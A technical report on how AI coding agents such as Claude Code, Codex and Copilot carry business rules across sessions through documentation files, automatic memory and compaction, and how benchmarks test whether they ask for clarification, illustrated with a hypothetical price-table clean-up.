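# Whether AI coding agents retain business context across sessions and ask for clarification when it matters

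## Coding agents, sessions and business context

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. To fix failing tests, it can run the test suite, find the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. A person may watch closely, check occasionally or not watch at all. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

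Whether a change to software is right often depends on the project's business context: the company's rules, priorities, promises to customers, legal duties, and reasons for building things the way it did. The code doesn't contain all of this information, and an agent that lacks some of it can write a program that runs without error but breaks a contract. It therefore matters to a team that hands work to an agent whether a business fact from one day's work is still available to the agent the next day, and whether the agent asks a person when it isn't.

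### The model, the harness and the session

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text that depends on that input and on its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and stored notes. Anthropic, for example, calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Harnesses differ a good deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that they gave the model between 0 and 37 tools.

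Bolin (2026) describes Codex's agent loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines its instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and control then returns to the user. That message usually answers the request, but it can also be a follow-up question. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a working research agent called Ark whose main loop takes only 18 lines of code.

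The model keeps nothing between requests. As Valente points out, the agent has to rebuild the context and resend it with every request. Continuity therefore depends on the harness even within one conversation. Codex resends the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls, with each new message from the user. Ark sends a short summary of which files it has read and which searches it has run, plus a full record of only the last four steps.

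The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both input and output, that the model can take into account at one time. When a long session approaches this limit, the harness performs compaction, replacing the history with a summary so that work can continue. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

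A session is one continuous run of work with an agent. In Claude Code, each new session starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier conversations. Each old conversation is saved as a file on the developer's computer, and the developer can resume it, which reloads its history. Ark can't resume earlier runs and starts each one with an empty memory.

Using a coding agent does not change the model's weights. Products' memory features store text outside the model and load it again later. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes such memory as external state (notes, earlier fixes, observations about the code) and contrasts it with a change to the weights. In a new session, the model can draw on general knowledge from its training, what the harness loads, and what the agent finds with its tools. It cannot draw on a private agreement from last month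 unless somebody has put the agreement in one of these places.

### Three kinds of project knowledge

Some knowledge about a project can be read from its code, such as how the directories fit together, which function calls which, and what command builds the program. An agent can find these facts with its tools and can often check them, since a wrong build command fails at once.

Conventions are harder, because an agent has to infer them. An agent can reasonably copy the way most of a program handles errors, but that may not be the team's policy. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) compares code with the architectural rules in its documentation files, which are text files of instructions that teams keep with their code for agents to load. Many of the rules describe what the team intends, and the code does not yet follow them. Where the code broke a rule, it had usually done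 so before anyone wrote the rule down. An agent that inferred the convention from such code would copy the violation.

Inference can also miss a rule altogether. In the case study *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old system to new technology. It kept the rules that the old code enforced through explicit validations but lost some that were hidden in optional parameters and configuration values. One lost rule stopped users from deleting certain consumption codes. The program loaded part of the list of protected codes from its database into a variable at startup, so someone reading the source code could tell that some codes were protected but not which ones.

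The remaining knowledge is outside the code. Contract terms are in a legal department's files, and the reason for a decision may exist only in the memory of the engineer who made it. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 more. Their interviewees reported that design reasons, historical constraints and project conventions often stayed in developers' heads, and that agents could retrieve only what someone had written down. One said better search would not solve this because "Some context simply is not in the code". Developers have always filled such gaps by asking each other. The interviews are self-reports, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so they are better evidence that the problem is familiar than of how often it causes harm.

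*PRAXIS* (2026) calls it impractical to require developers to write down every undocumented service contract, workflow convention and business-logic constraint. Part of the difficulty is that many of these are agreements between components, so no single file is the obvious place for them.

Better models will probably close some of the gap for conventions, but Gholinejad (2026) argues in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* that they cannot close all of it. His examples include why a program retries a failed operation only a certain number of times, which team owns a data field, and which approach the team tried and rejected. A more capable agent can infer more from code, he writes, but it cannot infer a decision that left no trace or know that somebody has since reversed a decision it did infer. This is an opinion paper by the developer of a tool for managing records of such decisions,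 but the point about traces holds regardless of the tool because it concerns missing information rather than skill. More skill could still help an agent recognise that something may be missing.

### An example: the old price table

In a hypothetical example, a subscription company raises its prices. During a session on the billing code, a developer tells the agent that customers on old contracts keep their old price, and the agent leaves their accounts alone. Nothing in the code records the promise. Some accounts still point to the table of old prices instead of the table of new ones, as they would if a migration were half finished.

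Some months later another developer opens a new session and tells the agent to clean up the old price table. The agent moves the remaining accounts to the new prices, deletes the table and runs the tests, which pass. The next invoices charge those customers more than their contracts allow.

For the rule to survive the second session, several things have to go right:

1. Someone, either the developer or the software, writes the rule down in a place that later sessions can reach.
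2. The harness loads the note into the context window in the session where it matters, or the agent finds it there with its tools.
3. The agent follows the note, even though the instruction to clean up seems to point the other way.
4. If no note reaches the agent, the agent notices that it does not know why some accounts still use the old prices.
5. The agent then asks a person before it acts, the person knows the answer or finds someone who does, and the agent uses it.

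The rule holds only if steps 1 to 3 all work, so it is less reliable than any single step. If, for illustration, each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would hold about 73% of the time. Steps 4 and 5 are the fallback for the remaining cases, but they depend on the developer who asked for the clean-up, who may never have heard of the agreement. Lyu and colleagues found teams that set their agents to pause rather than guess when knowledge was missing, and there too a developer had to find whoever had it.

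### Asking, seeking permission and reporting

Deleting the price table is a critical decision point, which is a moment when a wrong assumption would be harmful or hard to undo and a person has information or authority that the agent lacks. Both conditions are necessary. A badly chosen variable name is easy to change, so a wrong guess does little harm, and an agent should not stop at every uncertainty because questions take up people's time. Gholinejad observes that even an agent that foresees a decision's consequences better than the engineers do may have no right to make it. For example, an agent that knew all about the old contracts still could not end them on its own authority.

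How hard an action is to undo depends on where it takes effect. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, which the user can restore. Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Deleting the old prices from a project file would be a nuisance, but if they were deleted from the live customer database, the harness would have no copy to restore.

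At such a point an agent can do three things that people easily confuse. First, it can ask a clarifying question to get a missing fact, such as "Does any customer still have a right to the old prices?" Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and Codex can end its turn with one.

Unlike a clarifying question, a permission request such as "May I run this command?" shows the person an action but not the assumption behind it, so a developer who does not know about the old contracts will say yes. Permission requests also need not reflect any doubt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to approve every file edit and shell command, even routine ones. In Auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The number of permission requests in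 a session is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent has recognised that it lacks a fact.

Last, an agent can go ahead and report its assumption afterwards: "I assumed that no active contract uses the old prices." This takes little of the person's time. It is often good enough for a change to a file, provided somebody reads the report, but it comes too late once the invoices have gone out.

### How researchers test coding agents

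Most published figures on coding agents come from one kind of evaluation. The agent receives a task description and a copy of a codebase, and edits the code. The researchers then run tests that the agent has not seen. The agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks for which its code passes all the tests.

The best-known version is SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from resolved issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent has to pass two sets of tests on each task. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is solved. The second passes both before and after the original fix, and checks that the agent has not broken anything else. Hidden tests can be strict. On one task in Valente's own small benchmark, Ark's repair passed every visible test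 but failed a hidden one because the code raised the wrong type of error in one case.

A resolve rate measures a model and its harness together. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness.

Many of the original SWE-bench task descriptions were incomplete. In one task, a software library ignored a setting that users could specify. To pass, the agent's code had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. An engineer given that task would have asked the maintainers what they wanted, but the benchmark gave the agent no one to ask.

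OpenAI treated such tasks as faults in the test, and they are faults when the goal is to measure coding skill. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and removed a task if even one reviewer found a serious problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified, meaning that the description left out information needed to do the work as the requester wanted. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed, and it became the standard measure. Later experiments on asking for clarification also used it as a source of tasks. Other datasets in this format also assume that tasks should be well specified. For example, the screening prompt in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) assumes an issue description "sufficiently well-specified" to show what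 the correct solution should look like.

The review therefore removed the tasks where a question would have been most useful. The remaining tasks cannot show whether an agent would ask, because their good descriptions leave little to ask about and nobody is there to answer. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) also point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly by luck gets the same score as one that would have asked. In the price table example, such a benchmark would reward a clean deletion.

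Even task descriptions that are meant to be complete can have gaps. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classed 29 of the 113 tasks in a newer set called DeepSWE as underspecified, although DeepSWE's creators had written the descriptions from scratch and reviewed them. These gaps do not make the benchmark a test of whether agents ask for clarification, because an agent that misses an unstated requirement fails the task and the score does not show why.

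An agent may also pass because the model has seen the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 supplied the parameter, and its written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. A private company's business facts are not in public training data, so this kind of recall would not have preserved the old customers' prices.

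To test whether agents ask for clarification, researchers have to leave information out of a task deliberately and provide someone who can supply it. This is usually a simulated user, a language model that has the missing information and answers the agent's questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several benchmarks from 2026 that work this way, including Ambig-SWE, which takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified and lets the agent question a simulated reporter of the issue. Trinh and colleagues started from SWE-bench Pro instead, because leading models had memorised many of the Verified problems. Trained annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each task.

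## How agents carry information between sessions

Coding agents can carry a rule into a later session through two kinds of saved text: documentation files, which people mostly write, and automatic memory, which the agent or its harness writes. Claude Code has both, and Anthropic's November 2026 documentation describes them in enough detail to trace one fact, such as the promise to customers on old contracts, from a conversation into the next session.

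### Writing the note

Claude Code's documentation file is CLAUDE.md. Developers can edit it themselves, ask Claude to add a line, or run the /init command, which has Claude examine the code and draft the file. That draft will omit any promise not recorded in the code.

Anthropic advises adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a developer types a correction they also typed last session. That is soon enough for a build command, but breaking the price rule even once produces a wrong invoice. Anthropic also advises adding anything a new teammate would need to know. That would include the promise, but someone has to think to add it before anything goes wrong.

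Automatic memory doesn't depend on a developer remembering to write. Claude writes notes as it works, without a fixed trigger. It saves what it judges would be useful in a future conversation, and in some sessions it saves nothing. The notes are of four kinds:

- the developer's role, expertise and preferences
- corrections the developer made and approaches they confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that Claude cannot derive from the code or its history
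- where to find information outside the project, such as in an issue tracker

The price promise belongs to the third kind. This emphasis on what the code lacks is recent. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed build commands, debugging insights, architecture notes, code style preferences and workflow habits as examples of automatic notes. By November, Anthropic said that Claude skips architecture and debugging fixes because it can get them from the code.

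Codex writes its notes after a session. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memories*, the harness waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then turns useful context into memory files in the background. It skips short sessions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memories*, gives the default wait as six hours and describes two stages. First, a small model summarises each idle conversation from the last 30 days. Once enough summaries have accumulated, a second agent merges them into a full memory file and a short summary. Later sessions load the short summary.

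With this design, the model doing the work does not have to identify, mid-task, remarks that will matter months later. But the small model has to find one sentence about contracts in a long record of file edits and test output, and the note will not be ready for a session that starts an hour after the first one ends.

OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes how Codex can also build memory files from captures of the developer's screen. In principle, these files could include information from outside the coding session, such as a contract open in another window, although OpenAI has to process the captures on its own servers.

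### Shared and personal notes

Who receives a note depends on where it is stored. Claude Code has five main places:

| Note | Where it is | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's CLAUDE.md | A system folder that administrators manage | All users in the organisation, in every project |
| Project CLAUDE.md | The project's folder | The team, through version control |
| User's CLAUDE.md | The developer's home folder | One developer, in all projects |
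| CLAUDE.local.md | The project's folder, kept out of version control | One developer, in this project |
| Automatic memory | The developer's home folder by default | One machine, in this project |

A rule in the project's CLAUDE.md is shared through version control, the system a team uses to share its code and record each change, so colleagues can review or correct it like any other change. Automatic memory is normally visible only to the developer, and it doesn't carry over to a second computer or a cloud environment.

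Developers can easily put a rule in the wrong place. When a developer tells Claude to remember a rule, Claude saves it to automatic memory, where it wouldn't help the colleague who cleans up the price table. To get the rule into the team's file, where it would help, the developer has to ask specifically, for example with "add this to CLAUDE.md".

OpenAI gives similar advice for Codex. It describes memories as a "helpful local recall layer" and tells teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other documentation stored with the code.

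GitHub Copilot, the code-hosting company's coding assistant, does share automatic notes. According to GitHub's documentation of June 2026, Copilot stores facts about a repository (a project's code and its history) for everyone who uses the memory feature there, but keeps each user's personal preferences separate. Since May 2026, the prompt that asks permission to store a memory has shown whether it will be saved as a repository fact or a personal preference, as GitHub (2026) announced. Sharing makes the notes available on a second machine, but a false note then misleads the whole team. In its account of the design, GitHub (2026) called outdated, incorrect and maliciously planted memories its biggest concern.

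### What loads at the start and what loads later

When a session starts, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files from the folder where the developer launched it and every folder above it, along with the user's and the organisation's files. It joins them into one text, starting with the broadest in scope. No file overrides another, and if two conflict, Claude may follow either one. Claude Code loads each file in full but skips any file larger than 4 MiB. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

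A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only when Claude reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder. Teams can also write rules for certain file paths, which load when Claude works with a matching file. This saves space in the context window, but Claude misses a rule if the work doesn't touch the expected files. These later-loading files also have a tighter size limit. With a context window of 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), Claude receives at most the first 40,000 characters of each, plus a note to read the rest.

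Claude Code's automatic memory consists of an index called MEMORY.md, which lists the notes, and separate topic files, which hold the detail of each one. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. Since Anthropic recommends one line per entry, there is room for about 200 notes, or fewer if the lines average more than about 125 characters. If Claude writes past the limit, the harness saves the text but returns an error that includes an instruction to shorten the index, because the next session will not load the excess.

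Claude doesn't load topic files at the start of a session. It opens one when it needs the information, so the file's line in the index has to show why the note matters. "Billing notes" would give Claude little reason to open the file before deleting a table, while "Customers on old contracts keep their old prices" would give it most of the information it needs even if it never opened the file.

Claude can load a note and still not follow it. Anthropic says Claude treats both CLAUDE.md and automatic memory as "context, not enforced configuration". The harness sends CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the harness's own instructions, and Anthropic does not guarantee that Claude will follow it strictly, especially when instructions are vague or conflicting. Blocking an action regardless of what Claude decides requires a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point.

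### Updating and deleting notes

Business rules change, so there also needs to be a way to update or remove old notes. Claude Code deletes old conversation records after a set period, but it keeps its automatic notes until the developer or Claude edits or deletes them. When Claude writes a note with the standard header, Claude Code adds the time of the change, so Claude can tell in a later session how old the fact is. The timestamp doesn't show whether the company has since renegotiated the contracts.

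Copilot does more to remove old facts. It stores each repository fact with citations to the code that supports it. Before using a fact, it checks the citations against the current version of the code and discards the fact if the code no longer supports it. It also deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, although this period may restart each time Copilot successfully checks and uses the entry. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) claims that because of the check, "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

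That claim is too strong for business context. The check suits facts that code can confirm or contradict, and GitHub's stress test used planted memories that contradicted the code. No line of code confirms the promise to old customers. A note about the promise could cite the program that reads the old price table, but the check would then show only that the program still exists.

Agents can also lose information when they merge notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information over time, found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. The survey warns that merging can drop the exact identifier or date a later action needs while leaving a summary that still looks adequate. If the promise covers contracts signed before a certain day, an agent that reads only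 a merged note saying "some customers keep old prices" would know to be careful but not which accounts to leave alone.

### How the products compare

| Product and date | Who writes the note | Shared with the team? | Does it expire, or does the product check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md (November 2026) | People, or Claude on request | Yes, in the project's file | No automatic expiry; Claude can audit the files on request |
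| Claude Code, automatic memory (November 2026) | Claude, during the session | No | No automatic expiry; notes can carry the time of the last change |
| Codex, memories (May 2026; pruning, April 2026) | Background models, after the session | No | Codex prunes stale entries, according to Rombaut |
| Copilot, repository facts (June 2026) | Copilot, during use | Yes, with users who have the feature | Checked against cited code; deleted after 28 days without use |
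| Copilot, personal preferences (June 2026) | Copilot, during use | No, though administrators of company plans can view them | Copilot judges whether they still apply; deleted after 28 days without use |
| Gemini CLI, GEMINI.md (April 2026) | The model, with a tool for saving memories | The file is in the project's repository | Rombaut describes neither |

Whether an agent carries information between sessions depends on its default settings as well as its design. Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default in local sessions. Codex's was off by default in May and, at launch, unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. GitHub turned on Copilot's memory for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers in March 2026. It extended personal preferences to company plans in June, but the policy stayed off until an administrator enabled it (*Copilot Memory supports user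 preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). The teams most likely to have contracts like those in the example may therefore have no Copilot memory unless an administrator has turned it on.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also stores rules files in the project folder .cursor/rules/. Claude Code's /init command reads them and copies the relevant parts into CLAUDE.md, so a team that switches from Cursor to Claude Code can keep its written rules. Rombaut left both tools out of his source-code study because their agents' code isn't public.

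### Memory in open-source agents

Rombaut checked the source code of the 13 agents he included to see whether any information survived from one session to the next. Five kept nothing: SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, AutoCodeRover, DARS-Agent and OpenHands. He expected this of the first four, which exist mainly to run benchmarks where each task is independent, but found it more notable in OpenHands, which developers also use for everyday work. A sixth agent, Agentless, saved intermediate results so that an interrupted run could continue, but did not use information from one task in the next.

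Rombaut classified Prometheus and five command-line agents (Aider, Cline, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode) as having persistent memory, but this memory takes different forms. Aider loads a user-written settings file and keeps a cache of its code analysis. OpenHands also loads user-written instructions, but Rombaut did not count these as memory because the agent never updates them. By that test, Aider's settings file would not count either. OpenCode stores complete sessions so that a developer can resume them, which is different from giving a new session a note.

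The other four agents write down something they learned for a new session to use. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model add to its own instruction files. Codex uses its background process, and Prometheus combines a memory service with databases. Only these four could have saved the price rule without a person writing it.

The study examined one fixed version of each agent from early 2026, so its finding on OpenHands applies to that version. Other details have already changed. Rombaut found that Codex used gpt-5.1-codex-mini to extract memories, but by May, Vaughan was describing the same stage with gpt-5.4-mini. Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md files in June but did by November, under certain conditions. A team that relies on a particular memory feature needs to recheck it after updates.

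### Compaction: losing a rule within one session

A rule that a developer states can disappear before the session ends, when Claude Code compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary. Compaction runs automatically, but a developer can also start it with the command /compact. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the summary covers the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, the files Claude examined or changed, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. It leaves out the full output of tools and Claude's intermediate reasoning. The developer sees a message that compaction has taken place, but doesn't see the summarising itself.

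The harness then reloads the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder and automatic memory from disk. In the version Anthropic documented in November, it also rereads up to five of the files Claude had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If one of these is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude gets only its location. Rules for particular paths and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders had entered the context as part of the conversation, so they do not return until Claude next works with a matching file.

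Suppose the developer mentions the old contracts at the start of a long day on the billing code, then asks for the clean-up that evening in the same session. The promise was a passing remark, not a request or a pending task, so the summary may omit it. If it does and no note exists, the promise can't be restored from disk. The agent then has no more information about it than an agent in a new session, while the developer reasonably believes the agent has been told. A developer who foresees this can run /compact with an instruction to keep the price rule, or have Claude add the rule to CLAUDE.md first.

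Rombaut found seven compaction strategies among his 13 agents, which would treat such a remark differently. SWE-agent keeps the first and the most recent tool results and drops those in between. OpenCode first removes old tool output, keeping roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of it, and only then summarises the conversation, so a developer's remark may survive longer. OpenHands preserves the complete record and changes only what the model sees. Only Gemini CLI checks its summary, using an extra request to have the model look for critical information that the summary left out. This check should catch some omissions, but the model must still recognise that a remark about contracts is critical to work on billing code.

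A session can also lose the rule when Claude delegates part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. Unless the subagent is a fork, which inherits the conversation, it starts with a task description written by Claude, but without the conversation or the main session's automatic memory. Most subagents load CLAUDE.md, but in the May version the built-in ones for exploring code and planning did not. If Claude asks the exploring subagent whether anything still uses the old price table, the subagent can report which programs read it, but it can't account for the promise unless Claude included it in the description.

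### Where the price rule can be lost

In the example, one developer states the rule and another asks for the clean-up months later. If both use Claude Code, Claude may never save the rule to its automatic memory. If it does, the note is on the first developer's machine, so the second developer's session never loads it, which is enough on its own to produce the wrong invoices.

Claude is more likely to see the note if the first developer does the clean-up on the same machine, but the note's entry may still fall beyond line 200 of a neglected index and not load. Even if the entry loads, Claude may not open the topic file, because a request to delete a table does not look like a question about contracts.

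Codex has the same problem with the second machine. It also saves the rule only if the developer has enabled memories, the session is long enough for the harness to process, and extraction and merging both keep the rule.

Copilot's shared facts would reach the second developer, provided both developers have the feature and Copilot stored the rule for the repository instead of as a personal preference. The main risk is that the rule will be gone by the time of the clean-up, which comes months later, because Copilot deletes the entry if nobody's work touches the old prices for 28 days. This makes its memory a poor fit for a rule that matters once a year. Gemini CLI's note would still be in GEMINI.md after a year, but a colleague gets it only if the first developer shares the changed file.

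A documentation file shared by the team is available on a second machine and isn't subject to the 28-day limit, but whether Claude loads it can depend on which folder it is in. For example, a team might reasonably put the rule in a CLAUDE.md file in the billing folder. If the clean-up is a script in the database folder, Claude may never open a billing file, in which case the rule won't load.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no project CLAUDE.md or private CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. A developer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md to store the address of a test server therefore stops Claude from reading the team's AGENTS.md, including the price rule, on that machine. Colleagues will not notice because the team's file is unchanged. A setting makes Claude read both files.

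A short, specific line in the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder is the route with the fewest points of failure. It reaches everyone who has the current code, loads in full at the start of each session in that project, and is reloaded after compaction. But someone who knows about the promise has to write it down before the clean-up.

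## What project documentation files contain

Studies of public repositories find that developers' documentation files mostly cover how to test, structure and build the code. Little of the content is recognisably about the business.

### What developers write down

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 documentation files from 1,925 public GitHub repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for Copilot. The files are fairly short, with a median of 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex.

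To classify the contents, the researchers had three language models suggest labels for the headings in the Claude Code files. One researcher chose among the suggestions or wrote a new label, and three people merged the resulting 61 labels into 16 categories. Two people then read a random sample of 332 files and marked every category they found in each. They agreed on 80.3% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. These are the most common categories and some of the rarest:

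| Content | Share of the 332 files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as rules for commits | 65.1% |
| Build and run commands | 63.0% |
| System overview | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| Project management | 5.4% |

A file counted toward a topic if it had even one line on it, so the shares measure how many files mention the topic, not how much they explain about it.

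None of the 16 categories is business context. The closest is the system overview, because the researchers merged their early labels "Business Domain" and "Business Logic" into it. But that category also includes general descriptions, feature lists and known limitations. Their example overview, from the image-editing library Brightroom, describes what the library does. The share of files that contain a business rule is therefore probably well below 59.0%, although some rules may also sit under other headings, such as implementation details.

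The project management category is a better match for priorities and decisions. It includes task lists, timelines, success criteria and decision points, and one file points the agent to a folder of planned improvements to understand their priorities. Only 18 of the 332 files had anything of this kind. It is also hard to count automatically. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had GPT-5 label the same files and scored it on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, with a maximum of 1. It scored 0.94 on testing but 0.42 on project management.

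*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, used somewhat different categories. It examined 3,387 files from 1,000 public repositories, half of them above the median for popularity and half below, and found a section on "domain models" in 69.5% of AGENTS.md files and 64.0% of CLAUDE.md files. Such a section describes the main things the software deals with and how they relate, such as that a customer has a contract and a contract has a price. This background is useful, but much of it is also visible in the code, and it need not include the promise.

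The price rule would fit better among the do and don't rules, which appear in 80.1% of AGENTS.md files and 69.8% of CLAUDE.md files. Developers are evidently used to writing prohibitions for agents. The survey does not distinguish between prohibitions that protect customers and those that protect folders of generated code.

The percentages in both surveys depend on the sample and on who labelled the files. Security, for example, appears in 14.8% of files in the first survey but 36.3% of AGENTS.md files in the second. Developers may have started writing more about security, or the second team may have applied the label more broadly.

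A bigger limit is that all these repositories are public. Many open-source projects have no paying customers, so they have no contract terms to record, and a company is unlikely to publish what it has promised particular customers. Its private documentation files could contain much more business context, or just as little if the rules are left in contracts, tickets and people's heads, as the engineers Lyu and colleagues interviewed described. Shanto and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for private repositories, where most rules like the price promise would be.

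### Who to ask, and what a model can fill in

An agent that lacks a business fact needs a way to find someone who has it, but Shanto and colleagues found owner or contact information in only 25.6% of AGENTS.md files and 17.9% of CLAUDE.md files. In the price table example, this information could direct the second developer to someone who knows about the old contracts.

A model asked to write the missing sections can produce a heading without the knowledge that belongs under it. The same researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, a short summary of each of 62 projects and a checklist of the 16 categories. All 62 resulting files had a section on ownership, but the researchers point out that this does not show whether the sections name the right people.

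They also gave the model three example files for each project and compared 278 of the sections it then wrote with the developers' versions. Only 19.4% preserved everything the developers had asked for, while 61.2% preserved part of it and 19.4% omitted it. A stronger model with access to the whole repository would presumably do better on build commands and architecture, but not on a promise that nobody recorded.

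### How the files age

Many developers write the file once and leave it. In the first survey, 33% of the Claude Code files and about 40% of the Codex and Copilot files had only one commit, or recorded change. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 100 popular open-source projects had never edited their file after creating it. All 24 projects had remained active, and two had made more than 1,500 commits since.

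Shanto and colleagues examined the history of 448 files and found only one recorded edit for 40.4% of them. That figure is probably too high, because the history comes from a dataset of changes that coding agents proposed and would not include edits people made directly.

An old file is more likely to omit business context than to get it wrong. A rule about contracts can stay true for years, even though a build command in the same file may stop working next week. But a file that nobody has edited for 1,500 commits cannot contain a rule the team agreed on in the meantime.

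When developers edit these files, they mostly add to them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 edits and found that 92 changed the instructions rather than formatting or background notes. They counted 78 additions of lines or sections and only 19 deletions, so old instructions can pile up. If the team records the price promise, somebody has to remember to remove it when the last old contract ends.

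Edits to these files also often accompany or follow code changes, which favours technical facts. Shanto and colleagues found that 65.2% of edits to CLAUDE.md came in the same proposed change as edits to code. For Copilot's files, 48.2% of edits followed an agent's proposed change that had failed or drawn heavy review within the previous 14 days. The timing does not prove why developers made the edits, but a contract can be renegotiated without either event happening. The typical file also had only one recorded author, who may not be the person who hears about the new terms.

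### Conflicting instructions

Dos Santos and colleagues checked 100 files and found at least one of six common mistakes in 91 of them. The most common mistake was a minor one, repeating style rules that a formatting tool already enforces. This wastes space in the context window but rarely misleads anyone.

Contradictions are more serious. The researchers used a language model to check each file for internal contradictions. It flagged 28 files, and one researcher confirmed 16 of them. In the file for Inkline, a library of interface components, one instruction is to put new components in packages/ui/components and another is to create them in packages/components. About four in five of the 16 confirmed files were at least 200 lines long. The researcher reviewed only flagged cases, so the count may leave out contradictions that the model missed.

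Files can also conflict with each other. Among the more popular repositories with any documentation files, 42.2% had files in more than one format, usually because different agents read different ones. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository. The guidance was the same or compatible in 83.9% of pairs and diverged in the other 16.1%, so an agent would act differently depending on which section it followed. For example, Dawarich, an application for recording location history, has an AGENTS.md with instructions to check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier and a CLAUDE.md with instructions to use a different tool, Biome.

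The researchers labelled none of the 386 pairs contradictory, but they used that label only for instructions that an agent cannot follow together. Their "divergent guidance" category includes pairs that many developers would call conflicts, such as two different commands for installing the same packages. However, only 48.2% of the pairs covered the same part of the repository, and different parts of a program can legitimately have different rules.

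The more worrying case is a business rule that appears in one file but not the other. Developers can't easily spot the omission by comparing headings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical overlap between an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md in the same repository was 0.93 for topics but only 0.27 for the wording of headings. A developer who adds the price promise to "Billing rules" in one file may not notice that the matching section in the other is called "Payments".

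Neither study compared the instructions with the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* did so for architectural rules, but its method would work less well for a rule that the code does not record, such as the price promise.

### A case report: 26,000 lines of documentation

A file of 500 words cannot describe a large system. Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, gives an unusually detailed account of one developer's attempt to go further. Over 70 days of part-time work, he built a multiplayer game simulation of about 108,000 lines, with Claude Code writing all the code. His own background is mainly in chemistry. He also built up documentation for the agent in three layers:

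- A main file of about 660 lines loads in every session. It contains conventions, build commands, known failures and a table that matches parts of the code to specialist agents.
- Instructions for 19 specialist agents, about 9,300 lines in total, load when the main agent calls one of them. More than half of their content is knowledge about the project, such as how the networking code keeps players' machines in step.
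- A further 34 documents, each on one part of the system, load only when an agent looks them up with a keyword search. With the search program, they come to about 16,250 lines.

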